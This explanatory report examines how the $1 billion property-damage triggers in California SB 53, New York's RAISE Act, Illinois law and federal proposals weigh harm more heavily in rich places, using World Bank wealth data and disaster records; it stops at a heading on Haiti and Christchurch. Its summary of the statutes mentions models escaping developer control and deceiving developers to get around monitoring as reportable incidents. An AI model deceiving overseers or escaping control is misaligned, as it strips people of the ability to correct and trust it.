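# Geographic and income bias of dollar-denominated AI harm thresholds

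## What do AI dollar thresholds say, and do they count harm abroad?

In AI law and AI companies' own safety rules, a harm threshold is the point at which a harmful event counts as a catastrophe. American lawmakers and some AI developers have set two such thresholds side by side. The death trigger is a number of people killed or seriously injured, for example more than 50. The damage trigger is a sum of money lost, for example more than one billion dollars.

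The death trigger gives every victim the same weight, but the damage trigger gives more weight to harm in richer places, because a fixed sum is reached sooner where property and incomes are worth more. Economists argued over a related problem in 1995, when a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put a lower money value on deaths in poor countries than on deaths in rich ones. How much the bias matters for AI depends on each threshold's exact wording, what follows from crossing it, and whether it counts harm outside the lawmaker's territory. Whether it counts such harm is less clear than one might expect.

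### The California definition

Most American thresholds now follow *California SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 law formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer whose group revenue passed $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties.

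The law turns on one defined term, "catastrophic risk". This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release or use of one, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than one billion dollars of "damage to, or loss of, property". All the harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do one of three things:

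- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The law requires at least 51 victims. Deaths and serious injuries appear to be counted together, so 20 deaths and 40 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The law does not define "serious injury" or "single incident". The lack of a definition for "single incident" could matter a good deal for malicious software that spreads through many countries over weeks.

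The definition describes a risk, so it can apply even if nobody has died. Because a developer has to consider what a model might foreseeably do, the threshold mostly applies to hypothetical events and estimated losses.

A cyberattack falls under the second heading only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The heading therefore doesn't cover a criminal gang that directs a model step by step through a break-in, however large the loss. This is an odd gap for the damage trigger because, of the listed conduct, a cyberattack is probably the most likely to cause a billion dollars in damage without killing anyone.

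California's lawmakers also excluded some sources of risk. A developer need not count information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model of this kind, harm to which its model did not materially contribute, or lawful activity of the federal government. The last exclusion would cover a lawful American military operation abroad that used a frontier model.

Either trigger is enough alone, and the law does not combine deaths and property damage, so an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property does not qualify. An incident that destroys $1.1 billion of warehouses and hurts nobody does qualify, as does one that kills 51 people who owned almost nothing. A poor region can therefore reach the threshold through deaths, however little its property is worth. The dollar figure decides the matter only when too few people die or suffer serious injury to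 meet the other trigger.

### What follows from crossing it

SB 53's definition determines what developers must document and whom they must tell. Crossing the threshold does not by itself expose a developer to a penalty. The law gives victims no claim to compensation, though they keep any claims they have under other laws.

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework describes the capability thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. The developer chooses these thresholds, but the statute defines catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially changed model, the developer publishes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it also sends California's Office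 of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. None of these documents has to cover a scenario that falls short of both triggers.

Incident reporting under SB 53 depends only partly on the damage trigger. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, and only one of them is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Two others are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model. Each of these requires only a death or bodily injury, with no minimum number. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The deadline shortens to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but not if it threatens only property,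 whatever the amount.

One injury under either of the first two lists of events can therefore trigger a report, but a purely financial loss must exceed a billion dollars to count as harm from a catastrophic risk. The same act has a looser whistleblower part, under which the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to any property damage, however small.

Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches, and the penalty stops at $1 million per violation.

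### The copies and the outliers

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the triggers for "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". It also barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law in March 2026, replaced that whole article. The current New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban on release and uses California's wording, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, notes that the maximum penalties also fell by nine-tenths. A first violation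 now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

The death trigger thus became easier to reach while the consequences of reaching it became milder.

Illinois followed in July 2026, the third state to do so according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same numbers, reference to property and list of conduct as California's. Illinois added a yearly independent third-party audit, starting in 2028, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

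In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bipartisan bill in Congress with the same pair of numbers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Trahan's office, again refers to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers manage catastrophic risk acceptably. Its list of conduct appears to differ usefully in also covering help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" under the weapons heading, according to her office's summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This would include attacks that human criminals direct.

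In the draft bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, circulated among lawmakers in October 2026, the threshold limits when the government can block a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the scheme from the text that Politico published. The government could block a model only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent, came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond its developer's control, and involved either more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model. Under the state laws, a scenario below the threshold can be left out of a report, whereas under this draft the government would be unable to stop the model. The news site TechSpot,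 in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), illustrated this with the example of 49 deaths and $999 million of damage.

After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the draft. According to Stanciuc, that part was the wording on which state laws the bill would override, not the threshold. The threshold was unsurprising, since Anthropic (2026) had already recommended a definition in line with SB 53 in its June policy framework. That framework covers companies based on a $500 million revenue figure, which it adjusts for inflation. It doesn't adjust the damage trigger, which inflation also erodes.

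OpenAI's threshold is much higher than SB 53's. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company tests models for dangerous capabilities, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI uses this definition to decide which capabilities to track. Before it releases a model with a high level of a tracked capability, it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The framework is company policy, so OpenAI can change it at any time. An event with 300 deaths would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition.

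| Text | Death trigger | Damage trigger | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Company frameworks, published risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025) | 100 or more people | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | Safety protocols, incident reports, a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk |
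| New York, RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | More than 50 people | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | More than 50 people | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | More than 50 people | Same as California | Duties that grow with the developer's size, including assessment by licensed organisations |
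| Anthropic's federal draft (October 2026) | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion in "damages" in press accounts | Whether the government may ask a court to block a model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Which capabilities OpenAI tracks, and safeguards before release |

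### Property damage and economic damage

The money column mixes two quantities, property damage and economic damage. Property damage is the loss of things somebody owns. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", and New York and Illinois repeat the phrase, so the term covers software and data as well as buildings, machines and crops. Economic damage is wider and includes workers' lost wages while a port is idle, shops' lost sales, and a country's lost output in the months afterwards.

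Suppose malicious software shuts down a country's payment network for ten days. Banks spend $150 million to replace ruined equipment and records, thieves steal $100 million, and businesses and workers lose $2 billion in trade and pay. The economic damage is $2.25 billion, but on a strict reading the property damage is $250 million, a quarter of what SB 53 requires. A generous court might count some of the lost trade, since a contract right is a form of intangible property, but the definition doesn't require it to. Counting only property damage misses more of the harm to people who live on daily earnings and own little.

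Lawmakers in all three states settled one borderline case by excluding "the loss of value of equity" (ownership in a company, such as shares). If an attack destroys $200 million of a firm's servers and data, and the firm's market value then falls by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. Without the exclusion, a fall in share prices could make a modest incident qualify as a catastrophe, mainly in places with large listed companies.

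Summaries often blur the difference between property damage and other economic losses. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes all the American bills as using casualty or "economic" thresholds, with more than $1 billion "in damages". In law, "damages" means money owed for a loss of any kind. It is unclear whether the threshold in Anthropic's draft covers only property damage. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, writes "more than $1 billion in damages", while Stanciuc writes "damage", and neither mentions property. TechSpot, citing Politico, adds that the language mirrors California's, which makes property damage the more likely meaning.

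None of the three state definitions includes a method for valuing damage, such as whether to use market value or replacement cost, or what exchange rate to apply to losses in other currencies. Beginning in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois leave more room for changes, since the agencies in charge there must include any recommended updates to the law in their yearly reports.

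### Where the victims must be

SB 53's definition refers to "people" and "property" without qualification, and it doesn't mention California, the United States or any other place. Its wording would therefore cover an incident in which a model built in San Francisco escaped its developer's control and caused 60 deaths in Dhaka or destroyed $1.2 billion of property in Lagos.

The act's opening findings could support counting only harm in California or counting harm elsewhere too. They use the word "Californians" once, for people who stand to gain from AI. When they describe danger, they refer to "the public", "public safety" and "collective safety". "The public" could mean the public of California, to whom the legislature answers. But one could also argue that the legislators meant something wider, since they knew the word "Californians" and did not use it when describing harm. A clause requiring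 courts to construe the act liberally in line with its purposes somewhat supports the wider reading.

The rules for sharing incident reports mainly cover domestic authorities. California's officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign governments under that list. New York's responsible office may, at its discretion, share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign ministry. California's 24-hour rule is broader than its sharing rule because it requires disclosure to whichever authority with jurisdiction is appropriate to the incident.

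The literal reading conflicts with a presumption California courts apply, that the legislature does not mean a statute to cover events outside the state unless that intention is clear or can reasonably be inferred from the statute's language, purpose or history. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to let employees use California's unfair-competition law to claim pay for overtime worked in other states. But in *Diamond Multimedia* (1999), a case about manipulation of a company's share price, the same court held that the presumption did not bar claims by investors who lived elsewhere, because the wrongful conduct had taken place in California.

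SB 53 is closer to the second case, at least for a company based in the state, because it regulates what a developer writes, publishes and reports. A duty to report deaths in Dhaka would govern conduct in San Francisco, and the deaths would only trigger that duty. This seems the stronger argument, but it relies on an analogy to a securities case, which a court could distinguish.

Lawyers have given more attention to where the developer is located than to where the victims are. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, so Morrison Foerster concludes that it "may have extraterritorial application". That conclusion is about which companies must comply, which doesn't determine whose harm counts. For example, a law could cover a developer in Texas and still count only Californian victims.

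New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. The act therefore covers a model offered to customers there, but its definition of catastrophic risk again does not specify where the deaths or property damage must occur. The Illinois act has similar wording, but in the section that requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats the link to Illinois as a condition for the whole act and does not address where victims are.

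A similar presumption would apply to a federal statute. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and later cases, the United States Supreme Court asks what a statute's main focus is and whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the country. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft focus on developers and their models, so they would probably apply to an American company wherever the victims were. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a phrase such as "whether inside or outside the United States".

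The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For these models, the Act specifies no number of deaths or sum of money. CSIS counts infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm among what the European approach covers. The rules bind any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A disaster in Kenya that also disrupted European trade could qualify, but one that left European trade untouched would be hard to fit this definition, even if it killed thousands.

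No American state's definition limits where victims must be, though New York's law requires a link between the model and the state. None of the laws counts lost share value. No court has decided whether the presumption against applying laws abroad nonetheless narrows "people" and "property". A ruling may be slow to come because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The New York law and the first Illinois duties start in January 2027.

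If only local losses count, deaths and property damage abroad count toward neither trigger. If losses everywhere are included, a death abroad weighs the same as a death in California, and foreign property counts at its dollar value. For now, the developer who writes the risk assessment chooses between these readings.

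## Why is a fixed dollar amount reached sooner where people are richer?

The damage from an attack or accident is the number of people it hits, times the value of the assets each of them has, times the share of those assets it destroys. If T is the damage trigger, A the average assets per person and s the share destroyed, then the number of people an event must hit before the losses reach T is:

N = T / (A × s)

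The dollar threshold is the same everywhere, so the number of people who must be harmed to reach it depends on how much they have and what share of it they lose. If people have twice as much and lose the same share, half as many need to be harmed.

Suppose the same malicious software hits two cities of one million people each and destroys a tenth of each victim's assets, meaning their belongings and their share of offices, power lines and roads. In the first city, assets come to $200,000 per person, so each victim loses $20,000 and the damage reaches $1 billion after 50,000 victims. In the second city, assets come to $5,000 per person, so each victim loses $500. Even if the software hit every resident there, the damage would be only $500 million.

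A small, poor place can therefore fall outside the damage trigger altogether.

The share of assets destroyed will differ between the two cities. It may be higher in the poor one, where buildings are weaker and fewer firms keep backups, or lower, because less of the city runs on computers. Destroying a fifth of the poor city's assets instead of a tenth would bring the loss to exactly $1 billion, but only if the software hit every resident.

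### The World Bank's figures

The illustrative figure for the rich city is close to reality, and the one for the poor city is too high. The World Bank divides national wealth mainly into natural capital (such as farmland and oil), human capital (the value of workers' future earnings) and produced capital (factories, roads, intellectual property and urban land). Produced capital is the closest match to what California's SB 53 calls property.

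According to the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* (2021), average total wealth per person in 2018 was $621,278 in high-income OECD countries and $11,462 in low-income countries. Produced capital made up 35% of wealth in the rich group and 28% in the poor one, or about $217,000 and $3,200 per person, a ratio of 68 to 1.

If a tenth of produced capital is destroyed, each victim loses about $21,700 in the OECD city and $320 in the low-income city. Reaching the damage trigger then takes 46,000 victims in the OECD city and 3.1 million in the low-income city. If everyone in a low-income city of one million were affected, the damage would be about $320 million, which is below the trigger. Damage across a whole country can also fall below it. The Gambia has about 2.7 million people, and its total wealth in 2018 was $7,853 per person. If produced capital makes up the usual 28% of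 that, destroying a tenth of the country's produced capital would do about $600 million of damage.

Differences in the share destroyed could not plausibly close a gap this wide. Even if victims in the low-income city lost everything, the attack would have to hit 312,000 people to reach the threshold, nearly seven times as many as in the OECD city if victims there lost only a tenth of what they had.

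Farmland, pasture and forest could also be counted, since people own much of this land and a crop disease or a chemical release could ruin it. This renewable natural capital is 23% of wealth in low-income countries and very little of it in the OECD. Adding it would raise the low-income figure to about $5,800 per person and cut the number of victims needed to reach the threshold to 1.7 million, which is still 37 times the OECD number.

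More recent data show a similar concentration. According to the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024), three regions held 94% of the world's produced capital in 2020: North America, Europe and Central Asia, and East Asia and the Pacific. The other four regions had more than half of the world's people but held 6%, so produced capital per person was more than fifteen times as high in the first three.

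Li (2024) found in *Unequal wealth of nations* that inequality between countries in wealth per person fell before the 2008 financial crisis and has been stable since. Between 2014 and 2018, wealth per person grew by 1.4% a year in OECD countries and by 0.4% in low-income countries, so the poorest countries fell further behind the OECD. It grew faster still in middle-income countries, where a fixed dollar threshold was therefore becoming easier to reach.

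### Prices and exchange rates

Part of the 68-to-1 gap reflects lower prices in poor countries. Rent, haircuts and building labour cost less there, so a dollar changed into local currency buys more, and people own somewhat more than the dollar figures suggest. Purchasing power parity (PPP) converts currencies by what they buy at home instead of by the market exchange rate. The World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) explains that comparisons at market rates overstate the size of rich economies and understate that of poor ones.

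The World Bank's *Applying Purchasing Power Parities to the Changing Wealth of Nations 2021* (Naikal, Lange and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the Bank's wealth accounts by dividing each country's wealth by its price level relative to the United States. In 2018 that price level was 0.278 in India and 1.323 in Switzerland. Consumer goods and services that cost $100 in the United States therefore cost about $28 in India and $132 in Switzerland. On that basis, a billion-dollar loss is equivalent to a US loss of about $3.6 billion if it occurs in India and about $760 million if it occurs in Switzerland.

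The table applies both conversions to an attack that destroys a tenth of produced capital. The India row assumes that produced capital is 27% of Indian wealth, the average for lower-middle-income countries. The PPP figure for low-income countries uses the Bank's finding that their wealth is three times higher at PPP.

| | Produced capital per person, market rates | Victims needed for $1 billion | Produced capital per person, PPP | Victims needed for $1 billion |
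|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income OECD countries | $217,000 | 46,000 | $236,000 | 42,000 |
| India | $6,500 | 1.5 million | $23,400 | 426,000 |
| Low-income countries | $3,200 | 3.1 million | $9,600 | 1.04 million |

For an Indian city of one million, whether the loss reaches the threshold depends on how it is converted to dollars. If the attack hits everyone, the loss is about $650 million at market rates and $2.3 billion at PPP. The low-income city loses about $960 million at PPP, but these figures are too rough to tell whether that reaches the threshold.

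Adjusting for price differences lowers the ratio between the OECD and low-income groups from 68 to about 24. Lower prices account for a factor of nearly three, and the remaining factor of 24 comes from people having fewer buildings, machines and roads.

This may overstate how much of the gap is due to prices. Naikal and colleagues used consumption prices because separate PPPs for each kind of asset don't exist yet. Building a wall is cheap where wages are low, but a transformer or a server costs about the same in Sierra Leone as in Germany, and produced capital includes a lot of imported machinery. In 2024 the World Bank still described its PPP estimates as experimental. It found that the adjustment mainly narrowed the gap between high-income and upper-middle-income countries, so the poorest countries may gain less from it than the table suggests.

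Exchange rates add another distortion because they can move a lot while prices at home barely change. Egypt let its currency float in late 2016, and it lost about half its value against the dollar. The same Egyptian office block was then worth about half as many dollars, so an attack would have had to hit about twice as many people to do the same damage in dollars. In 2018 Egypt still had the lowest price level in the Bank's data, and its wealth per person was $18,271 at market rates and $93,317 at PPP.

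Naikal and colleagues recommend market rates for questions such as whether a country can repay foreign loans, and PPP for comparing material well-being. A hospital importing a scanner pays at market rates, but a family rebuilding with local bricks and labour does not. The state laws name no exchange rate, so their dollar amounts are most naturally read at market rates, which is less favourable to poor countries.

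### Losses that nobody prices

All of this assumes that somebody can put a price on what people lost. That is often impossible when the people are poor, and a loss without a price adds nothing to the total.

A developer estimating losses for a risk assessment can easily find figures for a bank's servers, but would struggle to find any for a house that a family built itself on land to which it has no title. The house may have no market value that a court would accept, though replacing it would take $1,500 and months of work. If an event destroys 10,000 such houses, the damage is $15 million at replacement cost and possibly nothing at market value. Figures for other losses are also hard to find. Uninsured household goods leave no insurance claims, and when a harvest fails, farmers who eat most of what they grow lose food but few sales.

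Such gaps probably affect the World Bank's figures too, since its estimates of produced capital rest largely on national investment statistics, which tend to miss self-built housing. People in low-income countries may therefore own more than $3,200 of buildings and equipment each. The true ratio would then be smaller than 68 to 1, but the unrecorded property wouldn't help them reach a threshold that depends on documented losses.

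Lost wages raise a different problem, because they have a price but may still not count as damage to property. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have counted "damage to rights in money or property", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. "Rights in money" could more easily have covered wages owed under a contract, but it would have done little for a day labourer not yet hired, who has no right to the next day's pay.

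The Bank's accounts suggest that counting lost earnings would not close much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Human capital is 50% of wealth in low-income countries and 64% in the OECD group. Adding it to produced capital multiplies the assets at risk by about 2.8 in both. If an event destroyed the same share of future earnings as of buildings, a trigger that included earnings would be easier to reach everywhere, but the ratio between the two groups would stay close to 68.

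Including lost earnings in the damage total would matter more for individual households. In any country, a renter who owns $2,000 of belongings and loses a tenth of them adds $200 to the total, even if the event also costs them three months' income.

The dollar total can leave out almost all the harm from losing a public service. Suppose an attack disables the pumps that supply a city of one million and engineers need 60 days to restore them. The new control equipment costs $3 million, which is property damage. If each resident spends an extra dollar a day on water from tankers, that adds $60 million, but this spending probably isn't property damage. No one is billed for the hours people spend queuing. Serious illness from dirty water would count toward the death trigger, but milder illness would not.

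Specialists also have trouble valuing water. The World Bank does not count it as a separate asset in its wealth accounts because it is hard to measure, governments regulate its use and price, everyone needs it, and the price of farmland and hydropower already includes part of its value.

### Rich and poor districts of one country

The formula works the same way inside a country. Suppose one district of a city has $400,000 of assets per person and another has $40,000. An event that destroys a tenth of each victim's assets reaches the damage trigger at 25,000 victims in the first district and 250,000 in the second. Exchange rates do not cause this difference, and adjusting for PPP would not remove it, because PPP is normally a single figure for a whole country.

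Where property is expensive, fewer buildings have to be destroyed to reach a given dollar amount of damage. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 destroyed more than 16,000 structures and did between $28 billion and $53.8 billion of property damage, according to the California State Senate. At that rate, roughly 300 to 600 destroyed structures added up to $1 billion of damage. In a district where the average building and its contents are worth $100,000, it would take 10,000 destroyed buildings to reach the same amount.

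The bias would therefore remain even if a court decided that SB 53 counts only losses in California. The damage trigger would still be easier to reach in Malibu than in a farm town in the Central Valley.

Averages per person hide the fact that damage depends on what property an event hits, not on who lives nearby. Poor districts often contain ports, refineries and warehouses. An attack that destroys a $1.2 billion refinery in a poor country meets the billion-dollar threshold at once, even if a foreign company owns the plant and the neighbours lose almost nothing. The same neighbours could lose everything they own in another attack without the damage coming near the threshold. So a poor place can reach a billion dollars in damage, but usually through the losses of large firms and governments.

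### The death trigger has no price in it

Assets per person do not affect the death trigger. If an event kills or seriously injures one in every thousand people it hits, it must hit 51,000 people to exceed 50 victims in either of the example cities.

If an event destroys a tenth of produced capital, valued at market exchange rates, it meets the damage trigger first in the OECD city unless it kills or seriously injures more than about one in 900 of the people it hits. In a low-income country the figure is about one in 61,000. Almost any event that hurts people physically will therefore reach the death trigger first in a poor country, and the size of the damage trigger will make no difference. But an attack that hit all one million people in the low-income city and seriously injured only 40 would meet neither trigger. In the OECD city the same attack would pass the damage trigger after hitting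 46,000 people.

Poor places may reach the death trigger sooner than rich ones. A long power cut is more likely to kill people where clinics have no generators, and a water failure is more dangerous where many children are already malnourished. Because more people die, the death trigger offsets some of the bias in the damage trigger.

The death trigger treats people equally only if someone records their deaths. Many poor countries register only some deaths. If officials record one death in three, 153 people have to die before 51 appear in the records. Serious injuries are even harder to count because people who never reach a hospital may leave no record.

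Linking a death to an event is difficult anywhere. When a cyberattack shuts down a hospital and a patient dies on the way to another, the death certificate will probably give a heart attack or stroke as the cause. Researchers can estimate such deaths by comparing total deaths with the number normally expected, but they need good records from earlier years.

Developers under SB 53 mostly assess events that have not happened, so missing death certificates do not directly lower their estimates. But forecasts usually start from the recorded death tolls of earlier events, and where officials missed deaths in those events, the forecast will probably be too low.

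## What do past disasters and cyberattacks show?

The two-city example implies that a disaster in a poor country will usually cost fewer dollars than a similar one in a rich country. The fullest record for checking this is the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT). A research group at Belgium's University of Louvain, the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), runs it. CRED lists an event if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. It defines economic loss as damage to property, crops and livestock, which is close to what California's SB 53 counts.

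### Deaths and losses by income group

*Economic Losses, Poverty and Disasters 1998-2017*, by CRED and the United Nations disaster office (then called UNISDR), reviews these records. It covers 7,255 floods, storms, droughts, earthquakes and other natural disasters, which killed 1.3 million people and did $2.9 trillion of recorded damage in 2017 dollars. The table's two loss columns cover only climate-related disasters, such as floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves, while the other columns cover every type.

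| Income group | Deaths per million people living in the affected areas (2000–2017) | Recorded climate-related losses | Those losses as a share of GDP | Disasters with any loss recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | $1,432 billion | 0.41% | 53% |
| Upper-middle | 92 | $567 billion | 0.60% | 40% |
| Lower-middle | 75 | $194 billion | 1.14% | 31% |
| Low | 130 | $21 billion | 1.77% | 13% |

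High-income countries had 27% of the disasters, 9% of the deaths and 65% of the recorded losses. People in an affected area were seven times as likely to die if they lived in a low-income country. Low-income countries lost far fewer dollars but about four times as large a share of their GDP. Asset values affect losses even when comparing two large economies. China had more disasters than the United States (577 against 482) but about half the losses ($492 billion against $945 billion).

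Dividing each group's total losses by the number of its disasters with a recorded loss gives a rough average of $1.8 billion per disaster in high-income countries and $200 million in low-income ones. By that measure, the average disaster passes the damage trigger in a rich country but reaches only about a fifth of it in a poor one. A few huge events, such as Hurricane Katrina at $156 billion, raise the high-income average, so a typical disaster in a rich country costs much less than $1.8 billion.

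Gaps in the records weaken all of these loss figures. EM-DAT has no loss figure for 87% of disasters in low-income countries. The missing losses make the low-income total too small, but they probably make the average too high, because officials are more likely to estimate the damage after a major storm than after a minor flood. The GDP shares have a similar problem. UNISDR averaged only over years in which a country had a recorded loss, so a country that records only its worst disasters looks harder hit than it usually is.

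The death rates are more reliable, though the sevenfold gap may be somewhat too wide. To calculate them, CRED estimated how many people lived in the districts or provinces that each disaster struck. In high-income countries it often knew only which state or province was hit, so it overestimated the number of people exposed and underestimated the death rate. Unregistered deaths in poor countries have the opposite effect, making the gap look narrower than it is.

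Differences in exposure do not seem to explain the gap in deaths. Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compared yearly disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries did not have fewer disasters than poor ones, but they had fewer deaths. Kahn estimates that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths, but these tend to be richer, so the effects of income and good government are hard to separate. The study covers only deaths, so it supports only half of the pattern.

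*Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* divided deaths by the number of people exposed, and losses by the GDP exposed, for the years 1980 to 2016. Between the 1980s and the last decade of the data, the death rate fell more than sixfold worldwide and the loss rate nearly fivefold. The gap between poorer and richer countries narrowed but remained considerable.

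The most direct test of the two triggers would be to count, for each income group, the disasters that killed more than 50 people and those that did more than $1 billion of damage. Neither UNISDR nor CRED's latest annual report gives that count. The Social Science in Humanitarian Action Platform's *Report on Human Cost of Natural Disasters* cites an earlier analysis of EM-DAT that found an average of 332 deaths per disaster in low-income countries and 105 in high-income ones. Both averages are above 50 because of a few enormous events, so they don't show how many disasters in each group killed more than 50 people.

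Most disasters kill far fewer people. In the data that economists Hideki Toya and Mark Skidmore used to study income and disaster losses, about 60% of disasters in OECD countries killed 20 people or fewer, compared with about 40% in developing countries. So at most about 40% of the OECD disasters and 60% of those in developing countries killed more than 50 people. Somewhat more would pass the death trigger if serious injuries are counted too.

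### The deadliest and costliest disasters of 2025

*Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), the latest annual EM-DAT report from CRED, covers 358 natural disasters in 2025, which together killed 16,607 people and cost $169.7 billion. The table lists the ten deadliest and the ten costliest side by side.

| Rank | Deadliest | Deaths | Costliest | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myanmar, earthquake | 3,820 | United States, Los Angeles wildfires | $53 billion |
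| 2 | Afghanistan, earthquake | 2,200 | Thailand, floods and Cyclone Senyar | $15.6 billion |
| 3 | Indonesia, Cyclone Senyar | 1,109 | Myanmar, earthquake | $11 billion |
| 4 | Nigeria, Mokwa flood | 1,100 | Jamaica, Hurricane Melissa | $10 billion |
| 5 | Pakistan, floods | 1,037 | United States, March storms | $9.4 billion |
| 6 | Sri Lanka, Cyclone Ditwah | 823 | China, floods | $5.8 billion |
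| 7 | Sudan, landslide | 400 | United States, May storms | $5.2 billion |
| 8 | Philippines, Typhoon Kalmaegi | 372 | Brazil, drought | $4.8 billion |
| 9 | Thailand, floods and Cyclone Senyar | 276 | United States, April storms | $4.6 billion |
| 10 | Nigeria, June to October floods | 238 | Sri Lanka, Cyclone Ditwah | $4.1 billion |

None of the ten deadliest disasters was in a high-income country, while four of the ten costliest were in the United States. Afghanistan and Sudan, the only low-income countries in the table, appear only among the deadliest. Damage from the Los Angeles fires was about fifty times the damage trigger. Officials counted 31 deaths, so the fires would have passed the death trigger only if at least 20 more people had serious injuries.

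Africa had 63 disasters, which killed 3,090 people and did $1.2 billion of recorded damage in total. On those figures, at most one can have reached the $1 billion trigger, but at least three met the trigger of more than 50 deaths. Those three were the two Nigerian floods and the Sudanese landslide. The Americas had 93 disasters, which killed 1,366 people and did $110.6 billion of damage, and at least six passed $1 billion.

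Europe fits the pattern less well. Its 22 disasters that year cost $0.6 billion in total, so none passed the damage trigger. But EM-DAT cites provisional reports of 16,469 preventable heat deaths in European cities that summer, which its totals exclude because heat deaths take so long to report. Heatwaves kill mostly old and ill people and destroy little, so in a rich country they can pass the death trigger without coming near the damage trigger. UNISDR counts 72,000 deaths in the European heatwaves of 2003.

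A single year is weak evidence, and some of these figures may change. The Thai loss includes indirect effects on GDP, and CRED expects it may have to lower that figure. The previous year looks similar. EM-DAT's *A Hot and Stormy Year* (2025) covers extreme heat that killed thousands of people in Asia and storms that cost the United States more than $100 billion.

Some countries have suffered damage equal to about a year's output without reaching a billion dollars. According to UNISDR, Tropical Storm Erika did $500 million of damage in Dominica in 2015, or 90% of the island's GDP, and Hurricane Georges did $600 million in Saint Kitts and Nevis in 1998, or 110% of GDP. Erika killed about 30 people in Dominica, and Georges killed about five in Saint Kitts and Nevis. Unless many others were seriously injured, neither storm would have met either trigger. A fixed dollar amount is harder to reach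 in any small country, even a high-income one like Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has only about 50,000 people.

### The earthquakes in Haiti and Christchurch

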